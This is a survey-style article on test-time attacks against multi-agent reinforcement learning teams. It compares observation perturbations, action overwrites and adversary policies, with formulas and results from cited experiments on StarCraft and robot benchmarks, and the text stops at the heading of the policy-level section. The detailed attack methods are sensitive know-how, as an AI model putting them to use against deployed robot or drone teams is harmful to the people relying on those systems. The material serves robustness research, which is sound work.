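# Observation-Level, Action-Level and Policy-Level Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, and the Case for Policy-Level Attacks under Black-Box Access

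## How learned agents act together and what an attack on them is

Reinforcement learning produces a decision-making program by trial and error. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several programs this way in a shared environment, such as robots in a warehouse, drones in a swarm or the players on both sides of a video game.

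An attacker can try to make such a system fail in three ways. An observation-level attack changes the input that a program receives. An action-level attack changes the action that the program has chosen. A policy-level attack leaves the program alone and adds another program to the same environment, one that the attacker has trained for the purpose. Many researchers consider the policy-level attack the realistic threat under black-box access, when the attacker cannot see inside the models. Whether they are right depends a good deal on how these systems learn and how people deploy them.

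### Policies, rewards and shared environments

Suppose two robots have to meet at one of two doors, left or right, and either door will do. Each robot is an agent, and everything outside it is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of distances, and picks an action, such as a motor command. The rule that turns observations into actions is its policy, written π. After each action, the environment returns a reward, a single number that the designer uses to express the task. Here both robots might get 1 when they stand at the same door and 0 at every other step. One run from start to finish is an episode.

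Training aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over the episode, usually with a discount on later ones:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a meeting at step 10 is worth about 0.35 and a meeting at step 20 about 0.12, so training favours robots that meet quickly. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey, defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return, averaged over the randomness in the environment and in the policy. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine which output the network computes from an input. An attacker typically aims to lower the expected return of an agent or team, which is called the victim.

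The standard model for several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It has a set of states (complete descriptions of the environment at one moment), a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state. The agents choose simultaneously, and the next state depends on all their choices. The number of possible combinations of choices, called joint actions, grows quickly with the number of agents. In a foraging game from Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer's textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), three robots with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five robots have 7,776.

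Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what the Markov game looks like from the position of a single agent i. In slightly shortened notation:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s)

Here T is the transition function, s is the present state, s′ is the next state, and a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i. The sum runs over all combinations of those actions. The other agents' policies, π₋ᵢ, are therefore part of the environment that agent i faces. When those policies change during training, agent i's environment changes too, even though the rules of the game stay the same. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it is one of the main reasons multi-agent training is hard. It also makes policy-level attacks possible, because whoever controls one of the policies in π₋ᵢ can change what agent i's actions lead to without altering agent i itself.

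Agents rarely observe the whole state. A partially observable stochastic game therefore adds an observation function for each agent, which gives the probability of each observation in each situation. Policies then usually use the history of observations, because the latest one may leave too much out. *SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) groups the causes of partial observability into three kinds: unpredictable events such as a blocked view or a noisy sensor, limited sensor range, and regions that rules or privacy keep closed. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a benchmark used throughout the attack literature, consists of 14 combat scenarios from the video game StarCraft II. Each unit is controlled by a separate agent with a limited field of view and fights a scripted enemy army. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), which introduced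 the benchmark, points out that a unit cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. A successor, *SMACv2* (2022), is also in use.

The reward functions determine whether a game is cooperative or competitive. The two robots share one reward, so their game is fully cooperative. Chess is fully competitive, or zero-sum, because one player's +1 is the other's −1. Much of the security research concerns games in which two teams compete and the members of each team cooperate.

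Perfect cooperation is extremely hard under partial observability. Amato (2024) notes in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, compared with polynomial time for a single agent that observes everything. Teams of any size therefore rely on approximations, which can have weaknesses that their designers never found.

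### Training together, acting alone

Most cooperative teams learn by centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, usually in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the full state and every agent's observations and policy. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations. The idea comes from planning research and, before that, from the theory of team decisions in the 1950s. Amato notes that nobody has formally defined the approach, and treats any information unavailable at execution as centralised.

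There are two main ways to train agents together so that they can later act separately. In the first, a central network, the critic, estimates the team's return from the agents' pooled information, and the algorithm uses these estimates to improve each agent's policy. After training, the agents run without the critic. In the second, the algorithm learns a value function for the whole team, which estimates the return that follows from a joint action. This function combines individual value functions, so each agent can later choose its action using its own function. QMIX, a frequent target in attack experiments, uses the second method.

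Either way, the agents coordinate at deployment by following conventions that training built into their separate policies. The two robots might have learned to use the left door unless something blocks it. This works well as long as both robots get the same information about the left door. If they get different information, there is no central controller to detect the mismatch.

Competitive agents more often learn by self-play. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish two senses of the term. In the first, all agents use the same learning algorithm. In the second, which is the relevant one here, a policy trains directly against itself. This kind of training brought the backgammon program TD-Gammon to champion level in the 1990s, and later brought other programs to a similar level in other games. Much of the work on policy-level attacks uses victims trained by self-play in robot games built on the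 physics simulator MuJoCo, where two bodies wrestle, block each other's way or contest a penalty kick.

Self-play in a competitive game would ideally end at a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. Ma and colleagues stress that self-play is not guaranteed to reach one in a finite amount of training. If it stops short, at least one agent could gain by switching to another policy, and in a zero-sum game that gain is its opponent's loss.

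An experiment that Michael Littman published in 1994 gives a feel for the size of the problem. Littman let two algorithms learn a simplified game of soccer, one against one on a grid of four by five squares, for a million steps. Independent Q-learning treats the opponent as just another part of the environment. Minimax Q-learning prepares for the worst opponent possible. Littman then froze one policy from each algorithm and tested it against a player that moved at random, a player with hand-written rules, and a player that had trained specifically against that frozen policy. The percentages of episodes won, as Albrecht and colleagues report them, were these:

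| Opponent | Independent Q-learning | Minimax Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Hand-written rules | 76.3 | 53.7 |
| Player trained against the frozen policy | 0 | 37.5 |

The policy that did better against the hand-written player won no games against the specialist. Even the cautious policy won less than the 50 per cent that a perfect minimax solution would win, probably because its training had not fully converged. The game is tiny and the learners store their values in tables, so the figures do not carry over to large neural networks. But the experiment shows that a policy's good record against ordinary opponents is poor evidence that it is safe against an opponent trained specifically to beat it.

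Attackers of deployed systems can often train against a policy that doesn't change, as Littman's specialist could. Ma and colleagues explain why with the example of a manufacturer that sells teams of drones or legged robots. An agent that keeps learning has to keep exploring, and exploration with physical machines causes malfunctions and crashes, so the manufacturer freezes the policy. Any updates may be months or years apart, and every customer runs the same policy in the meantime. This account of one industry is plausible, but it doesn't rest on a survey of actual practice, and it applies less to software agents whose mistakes do little harm. Where it holds, the attacker has a fixed victim, meaning one whose policy stays the same while the attacker trains against it. The other agents' part of the formula above then stays constant, which leaves the attacker with an ordinary single-agent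 learning problem.

### Small changes to an input

The best-known weakness of neural networks is the adversarial example, an input with a small, deliberate alteration that makes the network produce a wrong output. The classic case is an image that looks unchanged to a person but that a classifier mislabels. Researchers showed in 2017 that the technique also works on reinforcement learning agents, whose observations are inputs to a neural network.

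A perturbation is usually called small if it changes each input value by no more than a fixed amount, called the perturbation budget and written ε. Suppose one robot's sensor reports the distance to its partner as 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.05, the attacker can change that number to anything between 0.57 and 0.67, and can also change every other number in the observation by up to 0.05.

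To find the most damaging alteration within the budget, attackers commonly use projected gradient descent. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) give the standard form in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(xₖ)) )

The procedure starts from the true input x₀. J measures the harm, for instance how improbable the victim's best action has become. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each input value, the direction in which a small change increases J. The attacker moves every value by a step of size α in that direction, and Clip pulls back any value that has left the budget or the valid range. Then the cycle repeats. Andam and colleagues use ten steps, each a tenth of ε. (Since the steps go uphill on J, the method is strictly speaking an ascent, but the name has stuck.)

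Computing that gradient for the victim requires its weights. An attacker without them can train a surrogate policy to copy the victim's behaviour, compute the alteration on the surrogate, and hope that it also fools the victim.

### When an attack happens and what access it needs

An attack on a learned agent can take place during training or afterwards. Training-time attacks, or poisoning, corrupt the learning process, for example by falsifying rewards, so that the agent learns a bad policy. Poisoning has its own methods and defences. Test-time attacks, which include all three levels compared here, act on a finished policy in use. A policy-level attacker trains an agent of its own, but the victim's policy is already complete.

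A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, read access and write access. Read access is what the attacker can learn about the victim, such as its weights, network outputs, actions, observations or rewards. Write access is what the attacker can change, and it determines the level of the attack. An observation-level attack changes the victim's observations, an action-level attack changes the victim's actions, and a policy-level attack changes only the behaviour of the attacker's own agent. The term "black-box" describes read access and does not specify write access.

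Read access and write access are separate, although an attacker who has broken into a machine often gets both. Andam and colleagues study one attacker who can collect and alter the agents' observations, and another who can alter them but not read them. They compare the first to someone who intercepts messages between two parties and the second to someone who feeds a vehicle false GPS signals. Both attackers have very little read access, but both can write to the victims' inputs. The paper assumes this write access and does not address how an attacker would obtain it. In Ma and colleagues' paper, the attacker controls its own team, observes part of the environment, and may not tamper with anything else. Both papers describe their attacks as black-box, even though only Andam and colleagues let the attacker alter the victims' observations.

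For example, suppose again that the two robots are following their convention, which is to use the left door unless something blocks it, and that the left door is free.

In an observation-level attack, the attacker falsifies one robot's reading so that the left door appears blocked. The robot's policy still works as designed, but because the reading is false, the robot drives to the right door while its partner waits at the left one.

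In an action-level attack, both robots receive correct readings and both policies choose the left door. The attacker overrides one robot's motors and steers it to the right.

In a policy-level attack, the attacker controls a third robot, the adversary, and has trained an adversarial policy for it. Over many practice runs, the adversary has learned to park in front of the left door when only one of the two robots can see the door, and to move away before the other arrives. The first robot therefore turns right and the second goes left, even though all sensor readings are accurate and each robot's motors carry out the actions its own policy chooses. The attacker needs a robot, access to the building, and enough practice against these two robots, or copies of them, to find the right moment.

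## Attacks that change what an agent observes

The false reading that sent one robot to the wrong door is an observation-level attack in its simplest form. In general, the attacker sits between the environment and the victim and replaces each true observation o with a false one, õ. Leaving out the other agents' actions, one step under attack runs like this:

õ ∈ B(o, ε),  a ~ π(· | õ),  s′ ~ T(· | s, a)

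B(o, ε) is the set of all observations within the budget ε of the true observation o. The victim picks its action a from the false observation, but the next state s′ depends on the true state s, as *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) states in its definition. The attacker can therefore only induce actions that the victim's own policy would choose for some observation in B(o, ε).

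The usual objective is to make the victim's favourite action unlikely. If a* is the action that the policy ranks highest on the true observation, the attacker looks for the õ within the budget that maximises

J(õ) = −log π(a* | õ)

The attacker can use this J directly in the projected gradient descent procedure described earlier. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the task, because it assumes that the victim plays well and that any action other than a* is therefore a mistake.

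Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, extended the method from image classifiers to agents that played four Atari games, using a single gradient step per frame. With ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack often cut the agent's score by half or more. Storing the image in the usual 8-bit format erases a change that small, so the attacker would have to insert it after that stage. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, found that timing matters. Perturbing about 120 frames per game of Pong, at moments when the agent predicted it would score soon, did far more damage than perturbing 125 frames at regular intervals.

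Some newer agents are harder to fool. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked DreamerV3, which acts on an internal memory built up over many frames, in *CIVA*. On a simulated walking task, an older attack that treats each frame separately reduced the agent's reward by only 1.8 per cent. Their attack, which keeps the perturbation consistent from frame to frame, reduced it by 26 per cent. Both attacks had a perturbation budget of about 0.094, more than ninety times the 2017 figure. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the early Atari results clearly cannot be assumed to hold for every agent.

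### Why one wrong action may not matter

A wrong action hurts a team only if it is much worse than the right one and the teammates can't make up for it. If a false reading makes one of the two robots pause briefly on its way to the left door, the two still meet.

*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) tests attacks on simulated traffic. In its largest simulation, up to 20 cars cross four intersections, and each car can only stop or go. The cars send each other their observations, and the attacker alters some of the messages that one car receives. Without an attack, the average return was −28.2, with 0.14 collisions per episode. One attack used the usual objective and chose when to attack and which car to target by the ratio between the highest and lowest action values in the car's network. It changed the car's action at every attacked step, but the return fell only slightly,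 to about −29. A second attack used the same objective but attacked where the difference between those values was largest. When it attacked three quarters of the steps, the return fell to −261, with 22 collisions.

Since a car has only two actions, both attacks caused the same kind of error. They differed only in when the errors occurred and which cars were the victims. The rate at which an attack changes actions would be a natural measure of success against an image classifier, but here it is almost useless for measuring harm.

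Standen and colleagues also changed the objective so that it favours each alternative action in proportion to how bad the victim's network estimates it to be. With their own method of choosing when to attack and which agents to target, the new objective brought the return down to between −170 and −211, compared with about −31 for the usual objective. But the weights come from one agent's estimates, so an attacker needs another way to find out what would be worst for the team.

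### Finding the worst action, then causing it

*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) solved this by splitting the attack into two steps. The victims were a QMIX team of two Stalkers and three Zealots (StarCraft unit types) fighting an enemy army with the same units in SMAC. The attacker could alter one Stalker's observations. The other four units kept their policies and true observations.

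Lin and colleagues trained a new policy in the Stalker's place and rewarded it for lowering the team's reward. With the teammates' policies fixed, this was an ordinary single-agent problem. The resulting policy gives the action that should do the most long-term harm in each situation. An attacker could instead use QMIX's own network to find the action with the lowest estimated team return, but QMIX trains that network on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, so its estimates become unreliable once an agent misbehaves.

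Some harmful actions are hard to cause because the victim's network scores them far below its top-scoring action. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty that grows with the square of this gap, so that the policy tends to choose wrong actions that a perturbation can cause.

In the second step, the attacker alters the Stalker's observation until its network picks the target action. The observation has 96 numbers between −1 and 1, which leaves less room for changes than an image does. Changing one number, such as the unit's own health, tends to move the values of all actions in the same direction. The method therefore searches for pairs of numbers that, when changed together, raise the value of the target action and lower the total value of the others. It starts with small changes and tries larger ones only if the small ones fail.

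To separate the two steps, Lin and colleagues also controlled the Stalker's actions directly. The results were these:

| What determined the Stalker's actions | Average team reward | Games won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy, true observations | 20.00 | 99.8 |
| Random choice | 11.10 | 3.4 |
| Lowest value in its own network | 10.52 | 1.0 |
| The trained harmful policy, in direct control | 9.35 | 0 |
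| Its own policy, perturbed observations | 9.38 | 0 |

The normal win rate is 98.9 per cent, according to the paper's abstract. This attacker did almost as much damage by perturbing one unit's observations, which cut the reward by 10.62, as by controlling its actions directly, which cut it by 10.65. The replays also look alike: the Stalker leaves its team at the start, hides until its teammates are almost beaten, and then usually walks into the enemy's view and dies.

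The experiment is weaker evidence for the first step. A Stalker that acted at random already made the team lose nearly every game, so the trained policy could add little. The usual objective with a single gradient step did less damage than random actions and left the team with 28.7 per cent of its wins. This confirms that pushing an agent off its preferred action is not enough, but a very simple choice of target would have been nearly as damaging as the trained one.

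The perturbations added up to 8.3 on average across the 96 numbers in the observation, and because the method changes selected pairs, some numbers probably moved a long way. Zhou and Liu (2023), in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, allowed no number to change by more than 0.1. At every step, their attack searches combinations of victim and action for the most damaging one, using a learned estimate of the team's return. On the map that Lin and colleagues used, a QMIX team still won 52 per cent of its games with one unit perturbed at a time, and 10 per cent with two.

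The search helped most in mixed teams. On a map with three Stalkers and five Zealots, using it to attack one unit cut the win rate from 90 to 32 per cent, while attacking a randomly chosen unit with the usual objective cut it to 65 per cent. With eight identical Marines, the win rate was 84 per cent under the search and 90 per cent under the random choice, presumably because it matters less which unit is attacked. Each figure comes from only 32 games, so small differences mean little. For robots and other agents with continuous actions, *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) uses a learned model of the environment to find perturbations that steer the team towards a failure state.

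What the attacker needs changes between the two steps of Lin and colleagues' attack. The first step takes place in practice games, where the attacker chooses the Stalker's actions and reads its observations and the team's reward. The penalty also requires the action values that the Stalker's network outputs. Lin and colleagues call this black-box access, although many others would call it gray-box because the attacker can query the network. The second step takes place in the real game. There the attacker reads the Stalker's weights and its current observation, and writes only to that observation. (They suggest, without testing it, that a copy of the network could replace the weights.)

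### Breaking safety limits without losing reward

Some recent attacks aim for damage that an operator is less likely to notice than a lower team reward. In safe multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents receive a cost for dangerous behaviour alongside the reward, and training has to keep the expected cost below a limit. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) looked for perturbations that raise the cost while the team still earns its normal reward.

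Their attack also has two stages. It first chooses wrong actions for all the compromised agents together, because deviations that are harmless one by one can be dangerous in combination. It also allows for teammates who try to compensate:

max over a_M, min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)

a_M are the actions of the compromised agents, a_U are those of the others, and v is a small correction that the others might make. Q is a critic's estimate of future cost or, in a second variant, future reward. The attacker picks the actions that score highest even after the most helpful correction. In the second stage, gradient steps alter the compromised agents' observations until their policies output actions close to the chosen ones.

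Zhu and colleagues tested this on six agents that jointly control a simulated robot hand, attacking three randomly chosen agents with ε = 0.06. The table gives the average safety cost per episode for teams trained with each of four algorithms. The last column is for the stronger variant of the attack.

| Training algorithm | No attack | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
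| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 50.1 |
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 129.8 |

Under the attack, the MAPPO-Lag team's cost rose from zero to 21.4. Its reward also rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6, so someone monitoring only the reward would not have noticed the attack. In the bottom two rows, random noise did almost as much damage as the attack. The attack's advantage there is mainly that it is harder to detect, since noise lowered the reward of all four teams and the attack lowered none. An older method that raises the predicted cost without this coordination reached a cost of 18.6 on MAPPO-Lag. Both averages have a spread of more than 9, so the gain from coordination is uncertain.

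Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the extra cost from one attacked step. The limit is proportional to ε and to the square of the number of compromised agents, which suggests that an attacker gains more from compromising additional agents than from using larger perturbations. But the measured cost grew more slowly than the limit. On MAPPO-Lag it was 8.3 with one compromised agent, 10.7 with two and 21.4 with three. Larger budgets did not always help the attacker.

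The attacker in this study can read the global state, the policies' weights and the critic. Centrally trained teams usually run without the critic once deployed, so even an attacker who broke into every robot might not find one.

### Altering messages between agents

Agents in many teams exchange messages, and a message is part of what its recipient observes, so altering it in transit is an observation-level attack. In *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, Xue, Rabinovich and colleagues (2021) trained a model to generate harmful messages and found that many leading methods for communicating teams were vulnerable. They also built a defence that reconstructs the original message.

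The harm an attack does seems to depend heavily on the kind of message agents send. In Standen and colleagues' traffic simulation, the cars whose return fell to −261 were sending each other their raw observations. Other cars had developed a small code during training, using a method called RIAL. Their return was −25.8 without an attack, and no attack pushed it below −32.8. This may overstate how robust such codes are. A RIAL message consisted of two values, each 1 or −1, so two different messages were at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by no more than 1, which could distort it but not turn it into another message. In a separate navigation task, several attacks improved the team's performance, because a poorly trained agent sometimes does better when an attack steers it away from the action it would otherwise choose.

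A misleading message is an observation-level attack if the attacker tampers with what the recipient observes, for example by rewriting another robot's message or forging one in that robot's name. Suppose instead that the third robot at the doors is a recognised member of the group and falsely announces, in its own name, that the left door is blocked. This is a policy-level attack, because the robot has behaved badly without changing any other robot's input channel.

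### When the attacker trains a policy to perturb

The distinction between the levels looks less clear when the attacker uses reinforcement learning to produce the perturbations. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that there is a best possible way to falsify a fixed victim's observations, and trained a network to approximate it. The network receives the true observation, outputs the false one, and earns the negative of the victim's reward. Unlike an attack with the usual objective, it can take later steps into account, so it may let the victim take a good action now in order to lead it into a worse situation later.

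The weakness of this approach is that the attacking network has to learn to produce a large output, which in a video game is an entire image at every step. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, avoid this with an attack called PA-AD, which divides the work between two parts. A learned "director" outputs only the desired shift in the victim's action probabilities, which takes at most 18 numbers in Atari. An "actor", which involves no learning, then uses the victim's weights to compute the perturbation that shifts those probabilities furthest in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that the best director yields the best possible attack within the budget.

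Their Pong agent normally won 21 to 0. With ε = 0.0002, attacks using the usual objective lowered its average score difference to −10, and PA-AD lowered it to −21, the worst possible result. Zhang and Chen's method, with the same amount of training, left it at 20. On simulated robots, whose observations contain at most 111 numbers, that method did much better and beat PA-AD on one of four tasks. It also works without the victim's weights.

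Attacking a team of agents brings back the problem of size. In Zhou and Liu's experiments, a perturbing network of Zhang and Chen's type did little better than random noise. Zhou and Liu attribute this to the number of possible joint observations. They also trained the network to perturb every agent at once but tested it on one or two, which probably hurt its performance. Both learned attacks remain standard tests against single agents. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses them to measure robustness, and must train them again for each victim.

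In all these cases the attacker trains a policy against a fixed victim, but the attack is still observation-level because the attacker needs write access to the victim's observations. The perturbing network does not act in the environment. Its output goes into the victim's input, and the attack ends if the operator closes that channel. The terminology can be confusing, since *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such networks "adversarial policies", and Lin and colleagues use the same term for the policy that picks their target actions. *SAJA* (2025) perturbs an agent's observation and then the resulting action, so it needs write access to both and belongs to both the observation and action levels.

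Sun and colleagues would draw the lines differently. They argue that attacks on observations and attacks on actions are essentially the same thing, because both replace the victim's policy with another one. If h is the rule that turns true observations into false ones, the victim behaves as though its policy were

π_h(· | o) = π(· | h(o))

This equivalence correctly describes behaviour, and Lin and colleagues' nearly identical figures for perturbation and direct control fit it well. But one attacker needs access to a sensor feed and the other to a motor command, and only the first is limited to actions the policy would take for some nearby observation. The equivalence also doesn't cover the third robot at the doors, which leaves the victim's policy unchanged and changes only what the victim's actions lead to.

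## Attacks that change what an agent does

An attacker who can write to an agent's motor commands doesn't need to fool its policy. In an action-level attack, the agent chooses an action a from its true observation o, and the attacker replaces a with another action, ã, before it takes effect. Leaving out the other agents' actions, one step runs like this:

a ~ π(· | o),  ã = f(s, a),  s′ ~ T(· | s, ã)

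Here f is the attacker's rule for choosing replacements. There is no perturbation budget ε, because ã can be any action the environment permits. Instead, the number of steps at which the attacker interferes is usually capped. Hu and Zhang (2022) justify this cap in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* on the practical grounds that operators soon replace a machine that keeps failing, and a team soon expels a spy who sabotages it all the time.

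### Overwriting with the lowest-valued action

An agent trained with QMIX or a similar method picks the action with the highest value in its own value function, written Q(o, a). The most common attack substitutes the action with the lowest value:

ã = argmin over a of Q(o, a)

Suppose one of the two robots is two steps from the left door, where its partner is waiting, and there is a staircase behind it. The numbers below are made up, and γ is 0.9.

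| Action | Value in the robot's network | Lowest return if the attacker also overwrites the next action |
|---|---|---|
| Drive left | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Back up towards the stairs | 0.66 | 0 |
| Drive right | 0.53 | 0.43 |

The robot would drive left. The attack sends it right, which delays the meeting and lowers the return from 0.81 to 0.53. Overwriting a second action lowers the return only to 0.43. Backing up has a higher value than driving right because the robot would normally drive straight back to the door afterwards. But if the attacker overwrites the next action as well, the robot falls down the stairs and the two never meet.

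Hu and Zhang use an example of this kind to prove that the lowest-valued action need not be the most harmful. Their three actions have values of 50, 49 and 48, and only the action valued at 49 leads to a position where a second overwrite brings the return down to −100. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent acts well from the next step on. Choosing the action with the lowest Q-value therefore minimises the best return the agent can still achieve, but a different action may let the attacker do much more damage later.

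The attack also requires read access to the agent's action values. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) classify this as white-box access, though gray-box access would be enough. They also note that agents trained by pure policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, have no value estimates to read.

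### Choosing the moment

Hu and Zhang avoid the problem with Q-values by training an attack policy. At each step, the policy's reward is the negative of the team's, minus a penalty λ for every action it changes, so it learns to change an action only when the damage outweighs the penalty. They tested it on QMIX teams in SMAC, overwriting a single unit's actions, on one map with three Marines on each side and another where the enemies are Banelings, which explode on contact.

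| Attack on one unit | Marines: games won (%) | Marines: steps attacked (%) | Banelings: games won (%) | Banelings: steps attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.2 | 0 | 95.0 | 0 |
| Lowest-valued action, random steps | 48.6 | 20 | 87.1 | 25 |
| Lowest-valued action, steps where the values differ most | 26.7 | 40 | 78.0 | 46 |
| Lowest-valued action, learned steps | 0 | 10 | 53.6 | 29 |
| Learned action, learned steps | 0 | 19 | 7.6 | 19 |

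On the Marines map, the attacker only needed to learn when to attack, because the lowest-valued action worked as well as a learned one. On the Banelings map, the choice of action mattered a great deal.

Larger teams coped better with one compromised member. A team of 25 Marines normally won 98.4 per cent of its games, and it still won about two thirds of them when the attacker overwrote one Marine's actions at roughly 80 per cent of steps. Overwriting the actions of five Marines, each at about 7 per cent of steps, cut the win rate to between 16 and 19 per cent.

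### Attacking the agents that come to help

A team can survive a bad action partly because its other members compensate for it. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that targets those members next. For one step, it replaces a randomly chosen agent's action with the one that minimises the whole team's value function. Over the next three steps, it does the same to the group of "follow-up" agents most likely to respond to the first attack.

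To find them, the attacker calculates how far the first overwrite lowered the team's value:

ΔQ = Q_team(s, a) − Q_team(s, ã)

Here a and ã are the joint actions before and after the overwrite. The attacker then calculates how one learning update based on ΔQ would change each agent's action values, and next targets the agents whose values would change most. To time the attack, a separate network predicts the coming states and estimates how much team value would be lost if an attack began at each of the next 20 steps. The attacker favours the steps with the largest predicted loss.

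Across six SMAC maps, an undefended QMIX team won 98.7 per cent of its games when it was not attacked. Its win rate fell to 78.6 per cent under random overwrites, to 69.6 per cent under an older method that combines several attackers that each target one agent, and to 39.4 per cent under Wolfpack. A Wolfpack attack with three follow-up agents overwrites at most ten actions. On the map with eight Marines, one such attack per game cut the win rate from 97.6 to 11.4 per cent.

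Part of Wolfpack's advantage may come from the cap, which counts each attacked step once, however many agents the attacker overwrites. Attacking three agents therefore uses no more of the cap than attacking one. The choice of targets and steps also seems to help, since a version that chose both the follow-up agents and the steps at random did less damage.

### Cutting one group off from another

Wolfpack still relies on the team's value function, and Lin and colleagues had already warned that QMIX's value estimates become unreliable once an agent misbehaves. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that attacks based on these values often made units move back and forth without achieving much. Their own attack is designed to stop the agents from influencing one another and does not use value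 estimates.

At the start of each game, the attacker divides the team at random into two groups, G₁ and G₂. It then measures how closely their actions depend on each other, using mutual information:

I(a_G₁ ; a_G₂ | τ)

This measures how much group 1's actions help predict group 2's actions, given the history τ. It is zero if they don't help at all. In practice, a network predicts group 2's actions twice, once with a candidate action for group 1 and once without it, and the attacker picks the candidate that changes the prediction least. In the replays, Marines under attack retreated while the others fought, and a Medivac, a flying unit that heals its teammates, moved away from the wounded.

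The attack also zeroes the parts of each agent's observation that reveal the most about the other group. It therefore needs write access to both observations and actions, and belongs to both the observation and action levels. For four of the six maps, the table gives the percentage of games won by an undefended QMIX team and by one trained against Wolfpack.

| Map | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, Wolfpack | Undefended, interaction-breaking | Wolfpack-trained, Wolfpack | Wolfpack-trained, interaction-breaking |
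|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 96.0 | 38.8 | 0 | 83.3 | 0 |
| 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | 97.6 | 39.2 | 3.1 | 92.7 | 13.5 |
| 8 Marines | 92.8 | 14.6 | 7.3 | 85.5 | 13.5 |
| 10 mixed units | 98.6 | 29.5 | 0 | 95.6 | 13.5 |

Training against Wolfpack protected a team well from Wolfpack but hardly at all from the interaction-breaking attack. However, the two attackers had different budgets. On the two smaller maps, the interaction-breaking attacker overwrote one agent's action at every step. On the two larger maps, it overwrote the actions of up to four agents at about a quarter of the steps. It also hid information from the agents, so the damage from the overwritten actions alone can't be determined from the figures.

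Because the attack doesn't use a value function, it also works on teams trained with MAPPO, a policy-gradient method. It cut one such team's win rate on the eight-Marine map from 98.5 to 4.7 per cent. The attacker still has to train its prediction networks on records of every agent's actions and observations. Developers testing their own team can do this easily. Both papers use their attacks mainly to train more robust teams.

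### When the team does not know who is compromised

In the experiments so far, the team's policies were fixed before the attack began. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, ask what a team can learn while an attack is under way. In computer science, a Byzantine fault is one in which a component keeps running and appears normal but may do anything. Here an unknown set of agents, B, is compromised and stays the same in every episode. A central policy announces a planned joint action a, and the attacker may replace B's part of it with u:

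executed action = (a₋B, u)

The other agents carry out their part of the plan, a₋B. The team sees its plan, the reward and the next state, but not u or the action the agents actually carried out. Filtering out suspicious messages doesn't help, because the damage comes from the action itself.

Sun and Wang judge a policy by its security value, the expected return that it guarantees against the worst possible overwrites. The highest achievable value depends on whether the attacker sees the plan before acting. Suppose the two robots have one chance to meet, and the second robot is compromised. If the attacker sees that the plan is "left", it sends the second robot right, and the guaranteed return is 0 whatever the team does. If the attacker can't see the plan, a team that always chooses left still has a guaranteed return of 0, but a team that tosses a coin to choose the door will meet half the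 time, whichever door the attacker picks. In general, Sun and Wang prove that randomising doesn't help a team against an attacker who sees the plan, but can be essential against one who doesn't.

Sun and Wang also prove that no learning method can certify a team as secure from these records alone. A compromised robot that follows the plan for a thousand episodes leaves the same record as an uncompromised one. The team may score perfectly in those episodes and still have a policy that would fail badly if the attacker began to interfere. The guarantee for their learning method therefore includes an unknown term, the gap between the attack the team faced and the worst possible attack. These results are for a central policy and a finite set of states, so they don't carry over directly to neural networks that act separately.

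### Where a policy-level attack begins

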